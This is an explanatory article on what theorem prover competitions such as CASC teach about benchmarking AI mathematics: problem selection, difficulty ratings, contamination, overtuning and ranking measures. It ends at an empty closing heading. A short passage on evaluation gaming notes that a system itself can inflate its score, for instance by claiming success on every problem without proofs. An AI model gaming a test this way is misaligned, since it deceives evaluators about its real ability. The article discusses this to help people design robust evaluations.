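# Lessons from theorem prover competitions for evaluating AI mathematical reasoning

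## Theorem provers, their competitions and tests of AI mathematics

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches, without human help, for a proof of a statement written in formal logic. Developers have entered such provers in an annual competition since 1996. Most of the competition's problems come from a public library, so developers can practise on them, and the organisers have had three decades to learn how a prover can score well without being good at proving theorems in general. AI systems built on language models now prove theorems too, and their evaluators face the same difficulty, because a score on known problems may go up when a system reasons better or when someone has fitted it to the test.

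### How a prover works

A prover starts from axioms, which it takes as true, and a conjecture, which it tries to derive from them. Take three axioms about even and odd numbers, writing s(x) for the number after x:

1. Even(0): zero is even.
2. If Even(x), then Odd(s(x)).
3. If Odd(x), then Even(s(x)).

The conjecture is Even(s(s(0))), that is, two is even. Many provers argue by contradiction. The program adds the denial of the conjecture, "two is not even", to the axioms and searches for a contradiction. By axiom 3, two would be even if one were odd, so one is not odd. By axiom 2, one would be odd if zero were even, so zero is not even. This contradicts axiom 1, so the denial is false and the conjecture follows. The program matches patterns of symbols without any concept of number, so the same steps would work if "even" and "odd" were replaced with "red" and "black".

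Each step above is an instance of resolution, a rule that John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. It takes two statements, one asserting what the other denies, drops the conflicting parts and joins what remains. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fair search with this rule will eventually reach a contradiction if the conjecture follows from the axioms. If it does not follow, the search may never stop. For example, a prover trying to show that two is odd could work forwards from the toy axioms, deriving that one is odd, two is even, three is odd and so on, stopping only when its time ran out. Much of the skill therefore lies in choosing which statements to combine next.

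With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, people or programs write the proof and the assistant checks it. Trust in the result depends on the kernel, a small part of the assistant that checks every inference. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The task is to show that any product ab of two integers greater than one equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. The language model GPT-4o wrote a Lean proof with one idea, which is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. A few commands then call Lean's own routines for arithmetic and algebra, and the kernel checks the whole proof.

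GPT-4o acted here as a language-model prover, an AI system that uses a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose or in a proof assistant's language. When such a system works with a proof assistant, it usually proposes a step or a whole proof, receives the assistant's error messages and tries again. It can find a construction that no fixed search rule would have reached early. It can also write a fluent argument that is wrong, which is why the kernel's check matters. The categories overlap. For instance, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes a goal to outside automated provers and then tries to rebuild their proof inside Isabelle.

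### TPTP, CASC and the sister competitions

The competition is based on the TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) library, which researchers have used since 1993 to develop and compare provers. Each problem has a difficulty rating from 0 (every state-of-the-art prover solves it) to 1 (none does).

The competition is CASC, the CADE ATP System Competition. CADE is the Conference on Automated Deduction, and ATP stands for automated theorem proving. Geoff Sutcliffe of the University of Miami organises it, and a panel of researchers with no entries of their own oversees it. According to the event's web page, *The CADE ATP System Competition*, its aims include stimulating research, encouraging robust provers usable in applications, and bringing researchers together, as well as public evaluation. According to Sutcliffe's *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*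 (2026), the thirty-first contest took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026 with 23 systems. Each prover runs unattended on one problem at a time, on identical computers, with the same time limit of at least two minutes. The winner of a division is the system that solves the most problems and prints an acceptable solution for each.

Related fields also hold competitions. The SAT Competition compares programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. SMT-COMP compares programs that do the same for formulas that also involve arithmetic, arrays or other data. SV-COMP, the software verification competition, compares tools that check programs for errors. In 2025 its organisers evaluated 62 tools, on more than 33,000 tasks in the C language alone. Organisers and other participants from fifteen such competitions met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany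 in October 2025. Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues report in *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* that those at the meeting agreed that no universal method guarantees a fair and robust competition.

### Three ways of scoring AI mathematics

CASC uses only problems in formal logic. Tests for language models vary more in form, and the meaning of a score depends heavily on how the examiners decide whether an answer is right.

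The easiest method is to compare a final answer with a stored one. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. Our World in Data describes 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally hard ones in a fourth. A model submits its answer as Python code and gets one point or nothing. The developers have published only 12 problems, to limit leaks, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has privileged access to part of it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, an older OpenAI model, solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it did not. That is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce, though the numbers are small. Even when the problems are secret, answer matching cannot detect that a model reached the right number by bad reasoning.

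Experts can instead read and grade a written proof. First Proof, a series of tests set by research mathematicians, is a current example. For its third batch, released in October 2026, the contributors supplied ten research-level problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished. Five systems had 24 hours each, and thirty specialists graded the anonymised results for correctness, exposition and attribution. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank page scored zero for correctness, so bluffing was risky. A proof could pass with small, easily corrected errors. Jiang and colleagues report that a system named ProofCouncil passed nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven; the other three systems passed four, three and none. This method comes closest to how mathematicians judge each other's work, but it takes a lot of expert labour, with thirty referees for ten problems, and referees can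 disagree or miss an error.

When a system writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts or rejects it, however long it is. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark led by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures with no known solution to leak. Experts must still check that each formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the kernel can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement as written.

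### Four ways a score can mislead

Overtuning means adjusting a system so closely to known problems that its score overstates how well it does on others. Suppose a developer notices that an unusual search setting proves twelve problems in the TPTP library, all with the same number of axioms, and adds a rule that uses the setting for any problem with that number. The score rises by twelve, but the rule doesn't help users with new problems. CASC requires general-purpose techniques and forbids stored information about individual problems, but overtuning can be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. Stephan Schulz's prover E sorts problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of statements and the presence of equality. It then runs a strategy schedule, which is a list of search settings that each get a share of the time. In his entry in the 2026 proceedings, Schulz says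 that about 1,615 strategies have been evaluated on versions of TPTP and that 420 made it into the prover. The rules allow this because the classes are broad, but the evidence for every choice comes from the library.

Language models also raise the problem of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions. For example, a student might post a solution to a contest problem on a forum, and a model trained on the forum's text might later repeat the argument in a test. Researchers disagree about whether formal benchmarks avoid this. Tsoukalas and colleagues argued in 2024 that direct contamination of PutnamBench was impossible because nobody had yet written formal proofs of its problems. That argument covers only formal proofs, and a model trained on a prose solution needs only to translate it. Lean proofs may also appear online later. *Formal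 Conjectures* lists PutnamBench among the benchmarks with a leakage problem.

Selection bias arises when the choice of problems or results favours some systems over others. If most of a test's problems come from users of one prover, who submit problems it has solved for them, that prover has an advantage. Panellists at Dagstuhl thought organisers often draw problems from areas where existing tools already do well. Selective publication can also mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after posing about 4,000 problems to its system and selecting among the outputs. As Jiang and colleagues point out, neither count gives a success rate.

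Evaluation gaming is raising a score in ways that do not reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Both developers and the system itself can do it. A prover in CASC reports success by printing a set line of text. A program that printed this line for every problem would get a perfect score on a test containing only provable conjectures, if nobody checked its proofs. CASC's organisers run the provers on some false conjectures before the contest, which would expose such a program.

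### Scores in December 2026

Language-model provers have nearly saturated the two best-known formal benchmarks. The older, miniF2F, has 488 statements from school competitions and courses, half of them reserved for testing. According to a history compiled by Jiang and colleagues, the best result rose from 29.2% in September 2021 to 63.5% in August 2024 and 88.9% in April 2025. ByteDance's Seed-Prover then solved 243 of the 244 test problems, or 99.6%, in July 2025. These runs used very different amounts of computing, so the figures show the direction of progress better than its size. Since then, efficiency has improved more than the score. The system in *MechMath* (2026) solved 242 problems with at most 512 language-model calls for each, while an earlier system with the same score had needed up to 11,300.

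Smaller systems that anyone can download still fall short of this, but they too have become hard to tell apart. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares four of them on miniF2F. All four solved the same 203 problems and none solved another 22, so only the remaining 19 distinguish them. CASC's organisers avoid most of this waste by preferring problems that only some current provers solve.

PutnamBench has 672 problems in Lean. In 2024 all the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried proved less than 1% of them in total. On 25 August 2026 Logical Intelligence reported proofs of all 672 (*Aleph prover*, 2026). It had first corrected the formal statements of 28 problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections. The average proof took about six hours and cost $74. The company began with a limit of $100 per problem and raised it for those that remained unsolved, and the most expensive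 proof cost $1,469. Because the limit was raised, the full score doesn't show that the system can solve every problem within a limit fixed beforehand.

AI systems have also gone well beyond contest problems and proved major open results, including that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof after a day's work by the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library and by its users. They checked separately that the formal statement was the right one and that the proof was valid.

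Benchmark makers have responded to saturation in different ways. *Formal Conjectures* uses open problems. According to Epoch AI, ProofBench, from the company Vals AI, uses 100 private problems at graduate or advanced undergraduate level. Anyone can submit hard new problems for review to lean-eval, the Lean project's leaderboard.

### How far the comparison goes

The history of CASC is relevant to tests of AI mathematics because developers in both fields face similar pressures. TPTP is public, and so are miniF2F and PutnamBench. A win brings a prover's developer a trophy and some standing in the field. For a company it is also advertising, and Logical Intelligence puts its first place near the top of its product page. Developers in both fields optimise against the test or something close to it. Schulz builds E's schedules by counting solved problems, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5,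 a language-model prover, using the proof assistant's verification results as rewards. The two fields may even merge. The Dagstuhl panellists expected that generative AI might soon produce parts of solvers, or entire ones.

Theorem prover competitions and tests of AI mathematics differ most in how well outsiders can inspect the systems. Provers are small programs compared with AI models, and Sutcliffe publishes the source code of every system in the competition divisions, so anyone can read and rerun it. This helps even with provers that contain learned data. Oscar Contreras, an amateur programmer, trained part of his prover Drodi on TPTP problems. He explains that the learned data record general features, such as how many arguments a symbol takes, but not the symbols' names, and anyone can check this in the code. Outsiders have no such check for a model trained on much of the internet, and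 sometimes they cannot run the model at all. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents working at once, so other people can check the proof but cannot repeat the search that found it.

It is also much harder to ensure that a problem is new to a language model than to a theorem prover. CASC releases the new version of TPTP only after the contest has started, so the problems added to it are new to every entrant. A benchmark author who formalizes a theorem from an old textbook in Lean for the first time also creates a new formal problem, but the textbook may have been in a model's training data.

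## How a competition chooses problems and ranks systems

The TPTP library holds more than 25,000 problems, and a one-day contest has room for only a small fraction of them. Which problems are chosen can decide who wins. If most of them were equations from algebra, for example, a prover specialised in equations could win while doing poorly at everything else. CASC reduces this risk by running a separate division for each broad kind of problem and leaving most of the selection within a division to fixed rules and chance.

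CASC had four divisions in 2026. One contained theorems in first-order logic, where "all" and "some" refer to objects, and another contained theorems in higher-order logic, where they can also refer to properties and functions. The third, unit equality, contained problems in which every statement is an equation or the denial of one. In the fourth, the conjectures did not follow from the axioms, and a system had to show this, usually by describing a situation in which the axioms hold and the conjecture fails. Developers choose which divisions to enter, but under the CASC rules a system that stays out of a division counts as worse there than every system that took part.

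### From the library to the test

Sutcliffe, the organiser, first removes unsuitable problems. CASC excludes every problem tagged as biased in the TPTP library, meaning that someone designed it to suit or defeat a particular system, proof method or search strategy. Deciding what counts as biased is partly a matter of judgement. In some TPTP problems, for example, a contributor has removed axioms that the proof does not need or added a helpful intermediate result. According to *The Development of CASC* (Pelletier, Sutcliffe and Suttner, 2002), the organisers at first excluded these problems because the changes might favour one prover, but admitted them in 2001 after concluding that the changes generally help every prover.

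The next filter is the difficulty rating. To compute it, TPTP's maintainers sort the problems into classes with similar logical features and compare provers within each class. They disregard any prover if another one solves all the same problems and more. A problem's rating is the fraction of the remaining provers that fail to solve it. If seven of ten remaining provers fail, the rating is 0.7.

Problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99 are eligible, which means that more than a fifth of the provers must fail to solve a problem and at least one must succeed. With ten provers, at least three must fail, because two failures give a rating of only 0.20. Both limits exist because a problem that every entrant solves, or that none solves, cannot affect the order of the entrants. The organisers raised the lower limit to 0.21 in 1999. Pelletier and Sutcliffe (2001) report in *CASC* that the leading systems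 in the previous year's contest had solved many easy problems in less time than the organisers could measure. The rules allow problems outside the range if too few fall within it, but Sutcliffe needed none in 2026.

A computer then draws at random from the eligible problems, favouring those new to the library. The program computes its random choices from a number called a seed, which the competition's panel supplies so that the organiser can't try several draws and keep the one he prefers. In 2026 the panel members were Aart Middeldorp, Cláudia Nalon and Martina Seidl. The organiser still chooses the time limit and the number of problems, within bounds.

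Another rule limits how many similar problems the draw can include. TPTP contains large groups of problems that are variations on a theme, and the library comes with lists of them. If a category within a division needs N problems, and L of these lists each contain at least N/(L + 1) eligible problems, then no list may supply more than N/(L + 1) problems. Shorter lists don't count towards L because they could not exceed this cap anyway. With N = 100 and L = 4, the cap is 20, so the four lists together can supply at most 80 problems, and at least 20 must come from outside them.

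The cap is looser when there are fewer long lists. With only one long list, it is 100/2 = 50, so a single family of similar problems can still fill half the category. The organisers introduced the cap after a family of problems translated from modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) skewed the results of one category in 1998. Without a cap, a prover with a good method for one family could collect dozens of points for a single ability.

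### How many problems fit, and how many are enough

The number of problems depends on the available computing time. The CASC rules of 2002 give a formula for the number that is certain to fit:

number of problems = (computers × time available) / (systems × time limit)

The 2026 rules mention the same factors without the formula. The contest that year had 30 computers with two processors each, and each prover had its own processor, so 60 provers could run at once. The contest lasts about six hours, or 21,600 seconds. If ten systems attempt each problem and each may take 120 seconds, the shortest limit the rules allow, the formula gives 60 × 21,600 / (10 × 120) = 1,080 problems across all divisions. Ten is a realistic average because the 23 systems in 2026 made 41 entries in the four divisions, or about ten per division.

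This is a lower bound, since it assumes that every run reaches the time limit. Successful runs are usually much shorter. Vampire, a prover developed mainly at TU Wien, won every division in 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). In the 2025 results published by TPTP, its version 5.0 took an average of 6.6 seconds on the first-order problems it solved. Most of the computing time therefore goes to failed runs, and a longer limit adds a lot to it. A first-order run in the 2026 contest had a limit of 180 seconds, according to a TPTP log (2026). With that limit in every division, the formula gives only 720 problems. The extra minute helps few provers, because they tend to solve a problem quickly or not at all.

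The organisers also need enough problems for the scores to mean something. For the first two contests they used a standard formula from sampling theory. They wanted to be 85% confident that the share of problems a system solved in the test was close to the share it would solve among all eligible problems. The calculation takes the worst case, in which a system solves half the problems:

n = 1.44² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.15² = 23.04

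Here 1.44 is the number of standard errors for 85% confidence, and 0.15 is the permitted error. A correction then lowers the minimum when there are few eligible problems. With 100 of them, the minimum is 23.04 × 100 / (23.04 + 100), which rounds up to 19. With 1,000, it is 23.

These numbers are small because the permitted error is large. If a system solves 60% of 23 problems, the organisers can be only 85% confident that it would solve between 45% and 75% of the eligible ones. To reduce the error to five percentage points, they would need about 208 problems from a large pool.

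Two statisticians at the Technical University of Munich, M. Greiner and M. Schramm, developed a better method, which the organisers adopted in 1998. The organisers use a set of tables to find how many problems to select, given the number of eligible problems and the average confidence they require. Like the correction in the older formula, the method takes into account that the pool is finite. If the systems attempt 80 of 100 eligible problems, only the results on the other 20 are still uncertain.

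Both methods concern the share of problems that a single system solves. Ranking needs more, because estimates of two systems' shares can each be roughly right and still put the systems in the wrong order. In the unit equality division of 2025, Vampire 5.0 solved 263 of 300 problems and Twee, a specialist in equations, solved 258. Seven problems were solved only by Twee, so Vampire must have solved at least twelve that Twee did not. If the systems differed on exactly 19 problems and each was equally likely to win any one of them, a split of 12 to 7 or wider, in either direction, would occur about 36% of the time. If they differed on more, the lead is weaker evidence still. The result is therefore little reason to expect Vampire to do better than Twee on a fresh set of problems of the same kind.

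Tests of AI mathematics can have far fewer problems than CASC. The First Proof round of October 2026 had ten, and ProofCouncil finished two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Even if ProofCouncil passed every problem that Astra did, the two systems differed on only two problems, and if they were equally good, one of them would win both half the time by chance. The 2026 CASC rules set no statistical minimum for the number of problems and leave it to the organiser's judgement, but the first-order division of 2025 had 500, enough to make a lead of 50 or 60 convincing.

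### Why the scores are relative

Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of those 500 first-order problems, or 91%. The organiser had removed the easiest problems and those that no prover had solved, so this isn't the share of all theorems, or even of TPTP theorems, that Vampire can prove. The figure also isn't directly comparable with another year's, because the problems get harder as provers improve. When more provers solve a problem, its rating falls, and the contest excludes it once the rating is below 0.21. A prover could therefore improve every year and still score 91%.

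A problem's rating can also rise when neither the problem nor the existing provers change. Suppose four provers all solve a problem, so its rating is 0. A new prover then fails on that problem but solves some that the others cannot. TPTP's maintainers therefore include the new prover in the calculation, and the rating rises to 1/5 = 0.20. If another such prover arrives, the rating rises to 2/6 = 0.33 and the problem becomes eligible.

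To measure progress, the organisers also enter old systems. The previous year's division winners take part unranked, as does a fixed version of an older prover, Prover9. In 2025 Prover9 solved 119 of the 500 first-order problems, which gives some idea of how much the field has improved. The older Vampire 4.9 solved 466, eleven more than the newer version that won the division. Without the older version's result, observers might have taken the winner's score as a sign of progress.

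The ratings are based on existing provers' results, so those provers affect which problems are eligible. A hard problem that only Vampire can solve is eligible, but one that only an unknown newcomer can solve has a rating of 1 and is left out. The newcomer therefore gets no credit for solving problems that no other prover can. To address this, CASC lets developers submit their systems early. The organisers then include the newcomer's results in the ratings, which makes the problems it was first to solve eligible. Ratings also use results from provers outside the contest, so all the entrants, or none of them, may be able to solve a few of the problems. These problems waste time but cannot change the ranking.

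Closely related provers can also distort problem ratings. TPTP's maintainers ignore a prover only if another solves everything it solves and more. In the first-order division of 2025, Vampire 4.9 and 5.0 each solved problems that no other system did. If both versions are in the rating data, the maintainers ignore neither, and a problem that suits Vampire's general approach gets two successes instead of the one it would get from an independent prover.

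Until 2010, the problem ratings relied on results that developers supplied. Pelletier and colleagues report that by the 2000 contest, some entrants were submitting data to shift the set of eligible problems in their favour. For example, reporting the first solution to a hard problem would have made that problem eligible. Since 2010, TPTP's maintainers have run the provers themselves, on their own or shared computers, which makes false or selective reporting much harder.

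### Problems that AI models failed

Some AI benchmarks use a harsher filter than CASC's. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in which mathematics is the largest subject, accepted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. MathArena Apex consists of problems from 2025 mathematics contests that leading models had failed to solve. This selection produces a hard test quickly and leaves more room for improvement than a benchmark on which most models already score 95%, but it also understates the ability of the models used as the filter.

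Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on 1,000 candidate problems. Both always solve 400 of them and never solve another 400. On the remaining 200, each attempt by either model has an even chance of success, so each model's true score is 50%. The organisers let model A try every problem once and keep those it fails, which are the 400 that neither model can solve and about 100 of the uncertain ones. Model A scores zero on the resulting test because its failures were used to select the problems. Model B solves about half of the 100 uncertain problems, so it scores about 50 out of 500, or 10%, and appears to be ahead even though the models are equally good.

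If B is a later model, its developers can present the ten points as progress. The bias favours models that the organisers did not use for filtering, whether newer or the same age, over those they did. A close relative of A would probably score between A and B, because it would share some of A's failures.

Running model A again and publishing the new score removes the part of the gap due to luck, but not the part due to the models consistently solving different problems. If only A could solve 100 of the problems and only B could solve another 100, the filter would remove all of A's and keep all of B's, however often anyone repeated the test. It is safer to filter with models that will not appear in the comparison, or to judge difficulty by something other than model failure, such as how many human contestants solved the problem.

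The filter also raises the share of questions with a wrong stored answer, which lowers the scores of all later models. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong stored answer and that the filter model answers 90% of the others correctly. The filter removes 873 of the 970 sound questions, leaving 97, but keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty ones because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Faulty questions then rise from 3% of the candidates to about 24% of the finished test, and a perfect model would score only about 76%. A gain over the filter model may therefore be exaggerated, and later scores may stop rising because of errors in the test.

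CASC's upper limit on difficulty tends to put newcomers at a disadvantage, since it removes problems that no established prover has solved, including any that a newcomer could solve. The difficulty ratings depend on many provers, so one system's bad luck on a problem affects that problem's rating less.

Prover competitions sometimes reward tools for solving problems on which every tool has failed before. The Confluence Competition compares tools that check whether a set of rewriting rules gives the same result whatever order the rules are applied in. According to *CoCo 2026 Results* (2026), its Progress Award went to CONFident, the tool that solved the most "interesting" problems. A problem counts as interesting if, in at least one year, no tool solved it. The organisers keep this award separate from the category rankings, so readers can see progress on hard problems without mistaking it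 for overall ability.

### Ranking and the problem of near-clones

CASC ranks systems by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by the average time taken to solve them. The first contest, in 1996, also ranked systems by solutions per unit of time, but this produced the same order and the organisers dropped it.

The two kinds of ranking do not always agree. *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (Roussel, 2026) reports that this contest, for solvers of constraints on yes-or-no variables, has switched to PAR-2, the average time per problem with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. At CASC in 2025, iProver solved 367 first-order problems and E solved 364, but E took 19 seconds on average and iProver took 29. PAR-2 would put E ahead at any time limit below about 580 seconds. CASC also placed E higher, but because iProver printed fewer proofs.

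Neither ranking shows whether systems solve the same problems. This matters to anyone who wants to combine several provers or know which have contributed something new. CASC therefore also publishes a state-of-the-art contribution for each system. For every problem the system solves, the organisers calculate the fraction of systems that fail on it. They average these fractions, leaving out problems that all systems solve.

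The table shows an invented contest with twelve problems. A1 and A2 are two versions of the same prover, and their results differ on only one problem.

| System | Problems solved | Number solved | State-of-the-art contribution | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1–9 | 9 | 0.36 | 0 | 3.33 |
| A2 | 1–10 | 10 | 0.41 | 1 | 4.33 |
| B | 1–6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.83 |
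| C | 1–2 and 11–12 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.50 |

C solves the fewest problems but ranks first by state-of-the-art contribution. The other three systems fail on problems 11 and 12, so C gets 0.75 for each, and problems 1 and 2 do not count because every system solves them. However, a system's average can fall when the system improves. If C also solved problem 7, only B would still fail, so C would get 0.25 and its average would drop from 0.75 to 0.58. The measure is useful for spotting unusual systems, but it would be a poor basis for a prize.

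A system's marginal contribution is the number of problems that only it solves. A1's is zero, because A2 solves all the same problems, and A2's is one, for problem 10. These scores understate what the two clones contribute, because four problems (7 to 10) would go unsolved if both were missing.

Fichte and colleagues report that Lars Kotthoff of the University of St Andrews argued for the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, at the Dagstuhl seminar in October 2025. In each of the 24 possible orders of the four systems, a system gets a point for every problem it solves that no earlier system solves. Its Shapley value is its average score over all the orders. Each system that solves a given problem comes before the other solvers equally often, so this is the same as splitting the problem's point equally among its solvers. A1 gets a quarter of a point for each of problems 1 and 2, a third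 for each of problems 3 to 6 and half for each of problems 7 to 9, which adds up to 3.33. The four values add up to 12, the number of problems that the systems solve between them.

By this measure C overtakes B, which solves nothing that the A systems don't, and the clones still get credit for their strengths. But some incentive to enter clones remains. If A2 competed without A1, its Shapley value would be 6.67, while together the two get 7.67, so their team gains a point at the expense of B and C. Under its rules, CASC discourages similar variants and may require a developer to limit them. If a newer version of last year's winner is competing, CASC also leaves out the old version when computing state-of-the-art contributions.

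Kotthoff also pointed out that the usual measures undervalue systems that solved problems before others could. If A1 had appeared a year before the others, it would have been the first to solve nine problems, but its marginal contribution today would still be zero. A version called the temporal Shapley value accounts for when each system was introduced and what others could do then.

The 2025 first-order results show why a single ranking is not enough. Only one system solved each of 17 problems. Vampire 4.9 solved eight of these, cvc5 five, Vampire 5.0 three and CSI_Enigma one. A user who already had Vampire would have more reason to add cvc5, which solved 290 problems in total, than E, which solved 364 but none that every other system missed. Counting unique solutions also undervalues Vampire, because a problem that only its two versions solved is not unique to either.

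A language model leaderboard that reports only the share of problems solved does not allow this kind of analysis. Two models that each solve 90% may fail on the same problems or on entirely different ones, and many models share a base model or training data, so they are likely to be near-clones. Publishing each model's result on every problem takes the organisers almost no extra work and lets readers compute whichever measure they need.

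### The Dagstuhl panel on problem sets

All these measures depend on the mix of problems. In the invented contest, seven more problems like 11 and 12 would take C from last place to first. The mix can also change the ranking of real provers. In 2025 the first-order division had 100 problems without equality and 400 with it. Vampire 5.0 solved 91% of both kinds. Vampire 4.9 solved 87% of those without equality and almost 95% of those with it, which put it eleven problems ahead overall. If the two kinds had been given equal weight, Vampire 5.0 would have been ahead by about a tenth of a percentage point.

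Erika Ábrahám, Malte Helmert, Mathias Preiner and Laurent Simon discussed this instability on a panel at the Dagstuhl seminar. According to Fichte and colleagues' summary, they observed that different mixes of problems produce different rankings, and that a small group of contributors often shapes the available problems. CASC's tag for biased problems cannot correct this, because each problem may be fair while the collection as a whole favours some provers. Random selection cannot correct it either, since a random sample from a lopsided library is also lopsided.

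The panellists also warned that repeatedly using small or unrepresentative problem sets encourages overtuning and can turn a contest into a narrow examination. In automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions, Helmert said that a type of task becomes unsuitable for the competition once it has been used and published. So the organisers must keep inventing new ones.

Some competitions ask entrants to bring their own problems, and some rotate the problems from year to year. The panel thought both remedies worked well. It preferred creating special tracks, for example for systems that use machine learning, to excluding such systems. It also wanted researchers to get academic credit for collecting good problems. During the seminar, Daniel Le Berre started an initiative (mysolvertimesout.org) to make contributing problems easier, which might bring in more contributors. Kate Smith-Miles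 presented a method for finding gaps in a collection. It places every problem on a two-dimensional map according to its features, so that organisers can see which regions are empty and create problems to fill them.

The participants' conclusion that no universal method exists follows from these disagreements about purpose. A contest meant to find the best all-round prover needs a different mix of problems from one meant to encourage new approaches, and a ranking that suits one may be misleading in the other. They agreed that good practice depends on the competition's goals, the available systems and the customs of the field. They asked all organisers to explain how they selected the problems and what the set is meant to cover, and to publish complete results, including the failures.

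## Tuning to the problem library: the competition record since 1996

A random draw stops the organiser from choosing problems that favour one prover, but developers can still practise on every problem that might come up. Until 2001, CASC took its problems from a version of the TPTP library that anyone could download, along with the difficulty ratings that decided which problems were eligible. A developer could run a prover on all the candidates months before the contest, find the settings that solved the most and build them in. Organisers and entrants have argued for much of the competition's history about how much of this tuning to allow.

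### From 1998 to 2002

Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner report in *The State of CASC* (2006) that entrants in 1998 tuned their provers only for the eligible problems, which can make a prover worse for everyone else. Suppose a new setting lets a prover solve ten more eligible problems but makes it fail on fifty easier, ineligible ones that it used to solve. Its contest score can rise but not fall, even though the prover is now worse for users with ordinary problems.

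In 1999 the quarrel was about Waldmeister, a prover that specialised in equations, and the organisers took their first countermeasures against overtuning. Waldmeister's record made it an obvious target. It won the unit equality division at every contest in which it was ranked between 1997 and 2014, according to the entry in Sutcliffe's 2026 proceedings for FindProof, a new prover modelled on it.

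In 2000 the competition's organizers discovered that some entrants were changing which problems were eligible through the performance data they submitted for the difficulty ratings. The library's maintainers now collect the data themselves, but a developer who submits a prover early still gains an advantage.

Sutcliffe (2025), in *The 12th IJCAR Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*, measured this advantage for the 2024 contest. Of the 500 first-order problems, 74 were eligible only because a prerelease of Vampire had solved them. In the contest, the finished Vampire 4.9 solved 60 of these, and E, the runner-up, solved 11. Of six other problems that a rival, but not Vampire, had solved beforehand, E solved three and Vampire solved one. Vampire's net advantage over E was therefore 49 − 2 = 47 problems, or nearly a tenth of the test. This broke no rule, since any entrant could have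 submitted early.

In 2001 the organisers began to draw problems from a version of TPTP that they released only after the contest had started. Some of the problems were new, so developers could no longer practise on all the candidates. In 2002 the organisers added a rule that every technique in a prover had to be general-purpose and that entrants had to disclose their strategies. Withholding problems reduces the reward for overtuning even if nobody admits to it, whereas the rule on methods depends on honest descriptions and on the panel's judgement of what counts as general.

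### What tuning costs and what it buys

Critics complained that tuning was displacing basic research. Running a prover thousands of times on a library and keeping the best settings takes a lot of work, and it may teach nothing about how to search for proofs. Developers and organisers replied that the same work had produced strategy schedules and automatic modes, which select a prover's settings for each problem. Without these, users have to know which of a prover's many options suit their problem.

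In the 2024 contest's division for first-order problems with arithmetic, the prover cvc5 solved a group of 37 software verification problems, all generated by the tool Toccata, after 14 to 18 seconds each. One of cvc5's strategies solved 36 of them. Sutcliffe cites this to illustrate why a varied schedule is useful. Someone who verifies programs with Toccata gets those proofs without knowing anything about cvc5's options, although the same strategy may not help a user in another field.

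Prover9 gives a rough indication of how much tuning can add to a score, because its 2009 version competes every year as a fixed point of comparison. In 2026 Jeff Machado entered a new version with the same inference algorithms. It keeps the original automatic mode and adds 95 other strategies, a decision tree that chooses among all 96, parallel search on several processor cores, and a filter that discards axioms unlikely to matter. He reports that it solves roughly a third more problems than the old version on samples from TPTP. The old version solved 119 of the 500 first-order problems in 2025, so a third more would be about 160, still far below Vampire's 455. Some of Machado's gain comes from the extra cores and the filter, and a larger team might get more out of the same engine. Still, most of Vampire's lead seems to come from better methods of inference and search.

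Nick Smallbone's Twee is a contrasting example that supports the same conclusion. It does not adapt its heuristics to the input problem, and for CASC it runs several versions with different parameters in parallel. In 2025 it finished only five problems behind Vampire in the unit equality division.

Even so, Sutcliffe now shares part of the critics' worry. In 2024 he introduced a division in response to evidence that CASC might be encouraging incremental improvements and so contributing to slower progress in the field. Each entrant had to submit ten problems, and the organisers expected entrants to choose ones their own prover could solve and their rivals' could not. The aim was to shift some effort from breadth to depth. But 68 of the 80 problems came from the TPTP library. Only the developers of Drodi and E supplied problems from elsewhere, seven and five respectively. Vampire solved all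 ten of Drodi's problems and five of E's ten. Its success on Drodi's set is better evidence of general ability than another good score on TPTP would be, though seven outside problems are very few.

Organisers sometimes want entrants to tune. In 2023 and 2024, CASC included a division of problems generated by Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool. From a stock of 8,400 problems, the organisers used 1,000 in 2023 and a different 1,000 in 2024. They announced this in advance so that developers could tune on the first set and make their provers more useful to Isabelle's users. The announcement had little effect. One developer said he had been too busy with higher-order logic to tune anything for two years. The second set included 401 problems that no prover had solved in the tests before the 2023 contest, and the 2024 entrants solved 19 of them.

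Tuning a prover to Sledgehammer's output helps people who will send it more problems of the same kind. Tuning to TPTP is harder to justify, because the library collects problems from many sources and nobody's daily work resembles a random sample of them.

### The defences in 2026

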